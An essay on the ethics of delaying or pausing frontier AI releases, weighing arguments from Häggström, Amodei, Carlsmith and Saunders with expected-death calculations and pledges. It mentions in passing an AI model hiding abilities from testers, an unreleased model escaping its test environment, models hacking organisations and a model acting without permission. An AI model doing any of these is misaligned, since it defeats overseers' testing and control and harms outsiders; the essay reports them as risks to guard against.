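Häggström (2025), a Swedish mathematician, argues bluntly in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that restraint is a duty. He imagines riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody knew the probability of catastrophe, eight billion lives were at stake, and he, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he might kill. Häggström concludes that it is "morally impermissible" to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it will not kill everyone.

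Häggström does not think every person should have a veto, since one objector could then stop any large project. He asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He also accepts that some risks are too small to matter, though even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of extinction for the sake of advanced AI. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately, because 35 releases at 2 per cent each would make extinction more likely than not.

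The argument is weaker when applied to a single model. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, but this seems to be a judgement about where AI development is heading, and GPT-5 may have added very little to that risk. He answers that developers must prove their models safe and cannot yet do so. No finite set of tests covers everything users will try, a clever enough model could hide its abilities from the testers, and the testers have to run the model before they know whether that is safe. If he is right, two more months of ordinary tests may not be enough to make a release permissible.

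Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds by building carefully. This is a fair point, but it doesn't excuse the driver, who should repair his car first if that would make the jump safer.

### Choosing the means

A more moderate view is that the developer has an imperfect duty to protect people and may choose how, for instance by removing a dangerous feature instead of delaying the whole model. This view seems right about the choice of means, as long as the chosen method reduces the danger about as much as the alternatives.

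It is less plausible that the developer may choose whether to deal with the danger at all. A person who gives generously to road safety charities still must not jump the drawbridge with unwilling passengers. People have some freedom to choose which strangers to help, but much less freedom to endanger them. A developer that releases a model it knows to be dangerous is endangering people, and its spending on safety research does not excuse that. It has more freedom to choose when to help with dangers it did not create, such as a weakness in somebody else's software that its model could help to repair.

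### When waiting is a gift

A delay goes beyond duty only if the remaining risk is already low enough to permit release and the loss falls on people who agreed to bear it. Suppose a developer has met every standard that outsiders could reasonably demand, and its investors bought their shares knowing that it might give up sales for extra safety. If it then spends another two months looking for rare faults, it does something good that nobody could have demanded. Customers who wanted the model sooner lose a little too, but they usually have no right to a product before its maker chooses to sell it.

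These conditions make it hard for a developer to claim both that its technology is extremely dangerous and that its caution is generous. According to Häggström, Amodei said in 2023 that the chance of an AI catastrophe was between 10 and 25 per cent. If a company's next model carried a similar risk, the company would have a duty at least to delay it. Amodei can reply that his figure covers the whole industry and that Anthropic lowers the risk. The company's delays might then be generous, but only if its own contribution to the danger is small.

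### When waiting is wrong

The taxi case looks different if one of the passengers is having a heart attack. Suppose that waiting for the bridge would raise his chance of dying by 10 percentage points. The jump would then risk 0.04 deaths on average to prevent about 0.1, and the passengers might well agree to it. People who think restraint can be wrong believe the world is in a similar position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", partly because AI is already helping to find treatments. But Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out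 well if everyone does their job.

Carlsmith describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's attempt to weigh the harm of delay to people alive now. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the population. If safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom concludes that a delay of a few years at most would be justified, even if the initial danger is very high, because the case for delay depends on how fast the danger falls. By the same reasoning, a two-month delay has to lower the risk by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

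Carlsmith expects that safety research could easily achieve reductions on this scale for several years. He also calls it a "morally glaring omission" to ignore future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction and comparatively little from a delay. The calculation gives equal weight to a death that a developer causes and a death from disease that it fails to prevent. Most people think causing a death is worse, which strengthens the case for waiting.

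The danger of losing the lead to an authoritarian state depends on how long the delay is. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is that long, a two-month delay uses up between a sixth and a third of it. One such delay would therefore not lose the lead, but several in a row might.

### Someone else will build it

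A competitor at home may be much closer, and developers often say that if they don't build a dangerous system, someone else will. Häggström quotes Altman's remark from 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". He thinks this attitude helps explain why companies race but does not excuse them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, argues that technology, unlike gravity, is something people can decide not to build.

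Sometimes, though, a rival would build the technology anyway. Suppose a faulty model would injure 1,000 people if the developer released it now, and two months of work would remove the fault. If the developer waits, 60 per cent of the people who would have used its model turn to a rival's model with the same fault. The rival's model injures 600 people, so waiting prevents 400 injuries. Waiting leads to more injuries overall only if the rival's model is more than about 1.7 times as dangerous as the developer's faulty one. A developer that justifies releasing now by pointing to a rival therefore needs to estimate how many users would switch and how much worse off they would be.

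As in the stag hunt, a developer's prediction that a rival will release a model can be self-fulfilling. If two developers each release a model only because they expect the other to, both are to blame for the result.

The hardest case is when the rival is certain to go ahead and really is worse. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. If only the results mattered, George should accept, but Williams thought this reasoning overlooks George's integrity, because George himself would be doing the work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* uses the same idea to argue that it matters whether we build a bad model or somebody else does.

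People have this kind of integrity more clearly than companies do, and if Collins is right, companies' projects do not deserve the same protection as people's. But an engineer can refuse to work on a model for the same reason as George, and if enough engineers refuse, the company may have to stop.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why a developer might drop out even though others will carry on. One is that it will not accept being the one to destroy humanity, even if someone else is going to do so anyway. A company can have this reason without having integrity, as long as its duty not to kill is stricter than its duty to stop others from killing. But refusing can do great harm, and the victims would hardly care which company killed them. In the earlier example, dropping out raised the chance of extinction from 55 to 60 per cent, which is 400 million extra deaths on average in a population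 of eight billion.

Dropping out might also ease the race slightly for everyone else. Amodei admits that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, but thinks it can do more good by staying there. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's responsible practices spread because recruits, customers and the press begin to expect them. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. This is plausible for practices that outsiders can see. But Amodei runs a company that profits from staying in the race, and the evidence he offers is his own impressions, which don't show whether Anthropic has done more to spread caution or to speed up its rivals.

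A developer might also drop out because it wants to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. This resembles Kant's test. If every developer built whatever a rival would otherwise build, they would all build systems that none of them considered safe. But if only careful developers drop out whenever the danger is serious, careless ones will build the technology alone. A better policy might be to stop if the rivals who matter will stop too, and to offer this publicly so that they can accept.

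Carlsmith adds that a developer can still do safety research for everyone's benefit after dropping out, and would have more resources to spend on it. This would restore some of the influence it lost by falling behind.

### Rules for people in a race

Estimates of how careless a rival is, or how many lives a model will save, usually come from people who want to release the model. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, argues that such people should follow rules that would limit the damage if their estimates were wrong. He worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years and resigned after losing trust in its leaders. He defines a developer as racing when it thinks the world is better off if it wins, and for that reason does something that would otherwise be bad for other people.

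One of Saunders's eight principles is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs are not enough, though ten times might be, and independent reviewers should check the case. Suppose releasing a model now would bring benefits worth 2 billion dollars and cause outsiders 400 million dollars of harm on average. The benefits are five times the harm, so a simple comparison favours release, but under Saunders's principle the developer should wait. Waiting is reasonable if the developer could easily misjudge its own product by a factor of five.

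Saunders's other principles would make it harder for a developer to use a rival as an excuse for racing. A developer should write down in advance when it would stop racing, and keep checking how close its rivals are, since some may be close only because they copy it. It should also compare the harm of losing with the harm of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. A developer that stopped could stay in business and make its existing models more reliable. Saunders has the Manhattan Project in mind, and hopes he would have resigned from it, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb.

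Saunders admits that he fears the consequences of acting more than those of not acting, because some failures are irreversible. That justifies a wide safety margin for a model that might cause a catastrophe, but it is a poor reason to withhold a model whose worst fault is occasional bad cooking advice. The developer can correct that fault later, and people go without something useful in the meantime.

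### What a pledge changes

A promise can turn an optional delay into a perfect duty. It also makes the behaviour of rivals a much worse excuse for going ahead. If I owe you 100 pounds, I can't keep the money just because a thief would probably steal it from you anyway.

It is harder to say to whom a developer owes a public pledge. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that if you deliberately assure people that you will do something, you must do it unless they consent to your not doing it or you have some special justification. A single customer can give this consent, but the public has no way to decide collectively. It seems better to ask who relied on the pledge than to conclude that nobody can cancel it or that it was never a real promise. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. If a pledge was one of those practices, some of them may have turned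 down other jobs because of it, and they have a stronger claim than a stranger who read about it. Rivals that made similar pledges, and legislators who saw less need for a law, may have claims too.

A condition limits what a promise requires if people knew about the condition. If a developer promises to pause unless a rival releases an equally dangerous model, and a rival does, the developer can continue without breaking its promise. But a condition can make a pledge nearly worthless. Anthropic has offered to pause if every rival does the same, and Tech Trenches complains that it will never have to, because at least one rival will always refuse.

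A pledge is also weaker when the developer decides whether its condition holds. Saunders recalls that the first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model at the Critical level. He and others objected, and OpenAI then committed not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. When Astra reached that level for cybersecurity in 2026, OpenAI itself judged its safeguards sufficient. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely has a similar weakness, since it depends entirely on what the company believes.

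Announcing a change does not by itself release someone from a promise, because otherwise anyone could escape a promise by making an announcement. Notice counts for more if the pledge openly allowed changes and has not yet come due. Suppose a developer has pledged two months of tests, but says in March that models finished after September will get only six weeks. People who relied on the pledge have time to object or make other plans. If the developer instead announces in June that a finished model awaiting tests will get only six weeks, it breaks its promise despite the announcement.

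Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause falls between these cases. The policy allowed revisions, so an outsider who had read it could not treat a pause as guaranteed. Employees who had joined because of the commitment had a stronger complaint, and Anthropic owed them at least notice and an honest explanation. If it had dropped the commitment because a particular model was about to trigger a pause, that would effectively have been a breach, but nobody has shown that this was the reason.

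A developer should sometimes break a promise. If patients would die because it kept a pledge to test for two months, the developer should probably break the pledge, explain why and make amends to those who relied on it.

### Should companies decide at all?

Häggström's demand for collective consent raises the question of why a company should decide how much danger the public must accept. Lechterman's *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor* describes a traditional view in political philosophy that principles of justice apply to a society's main institutions and only indirectly to firms. On this view, a developer that regulates itself for the sake of justice or democracy may be engaged in "an illegitimate privatization of public responsibilities". Lechterman thinks that AI strains this division of labour between institutions and firms, and that the division needs at least a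 major upgrade.

The complaint has some force against Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The company decided whom to protect first when it chose which organisations could use the model to repair their systems, and that looks like a government's job. But releasing the model to everyone would also have affected the public, and might have helped attackers before defenders. The complaint is much weaker against a developer that delays a release to repair a fault in its own model, because firms must avoid injuring people under any division of labour between firms and governments.

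A state is better placed than a developer to decide how much risk is acceptable and to make rivals obey the same limit. Carlsmith thinks a company whose product might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and get a neutral third party to approve it. He points out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, so a regulator need not control the technology itself. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a model's training and internal use as well as its sale. A law like this would turn many optional delays into legal duties, and developers could no longer complain that their rivals would not wait.

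Asking for a law does not replace restraint, however, because until the law exists a company still has to decide what to do with its own models. The title *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried 2026) captures the oddity of a company asking others to slow a race in which it is one of the leaders. Developers may also resist oversight when legislators propose it. Saunders criticised Anthropic for persuading Californian legislators to remove a new advisory body from SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI safety. Anthropic thought the body's mandate was too vague. Saunders considered OpenAI's opposition to the bill much worse.

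### The two-month delay again

To see which facts matter most in the case of the two-month delay, suppose that an accident with the model would kill 10,000 outsiders, that two months of tests would cut the chance of an accident by 80%, and that the delay would still cost 500 million dollars.

| Facts | Average deaths if the developer releases now | Average deaths if it waits | Verdict on waiting |
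|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of an accident is 1 in 100 | 100 | 20 | Required |
| The same, but removing one feature would cut the risk as much | 100 | 20 | One of two ways to do its duty |
| The chance is 1 in 1,000, and the owners have agreed to such losses | 10 | 2 | Probably beyond duty |
| The same, but the developer has promised the tests | 10 | 2 | Required by the promise |
| The chance is 1 in 1,000, but 30 patients would die without the model | 10 | 32 | Wrong |
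| The chance is 1 in 1,000, but a careless rival would fill the gap and kill 12 | 10 | 14 | Probably wrong |

In the first row, waiting saves 80 lives on average, at about 6 million dollars each. American regulators typically value preventing one death at roughly 13 million dollars, so society often expects companies to pay this much. When the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, saving each life costs more than 60 million dollars, and the developer can reasonably say that the model was already safe enough. The comparison is rough, and people who impose a danger on strangers without asking them may owe more than the regulators' figure.

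The last row is less certain than the patients' case because the rival, not the developer, would cause most of the deaths. Someone who thinks a company's duty not to kill is much stricter than its duty to prevent killing could still say the developer should wait.

If the accident would kill everyone, a much smaller chance of it is enough to make waiting a duty. Cutting a one-in-a-million risk by four-fifths would save 6,400 lives on average, at a cost of about 78,000 dollars per life. Anyone who trusts this calculation should conclude that developers have a duty to accept nearly every delay that reduces such a risk. Häggström hesitates to rely on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, so he would not treat the calculation as decisive.

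If a buyer offers an extra 600 million dollars for a tested model, waiting becomes profitable, but the number of deaths in the table stays the same. The offer therefore doesn't change whether waiting is a duty or whether it is wrong because patients would die.

### Two decisions from the record

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining closely resembles the invented case, and the evidence favours a moral reading more than it does for most such acts. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. Investors could also read about the delay before they bought Anthropic's shares, so they had accepted this kind of loss. WPXI reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.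 Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means.

Even if the motive was good, part of the delay was probably a duty. One aim was to protect the model's weights from theft, and Anthropic had promised the White House in 2023 that it would invest in such protection. Mathur reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, so it evidently had much left to do. The work on alignment is harder to judge. If a model trained to the old standard would have been too dangerous, Anthropic had to raise the standard, and delaying was one way to do so. Otherwise, the extra time was more than its duty required. Outsiders cannot tell which without a reliable estimate of the risk. It is hard to argue that the delay was wrong, since Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale and six weeks was unlikely to let a less careful rival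 take the lead.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the realist view better. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked other organisations. Another scandal would have been expensive for OpenAI, so a company that cared only about profit would probably have made the same decision.

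OpenAI also had a duty to make this decision, whatever its motive. It knew that the model sometimes acted without permission, and the people the model might have harmed had not agreed to the danger. Customers lost little by waiting, because they could still use GPT-6 Astra. A seller owes the public at least this much restraint, just as Johnson & Johnson had a duty to stop selling poisoned capsules.
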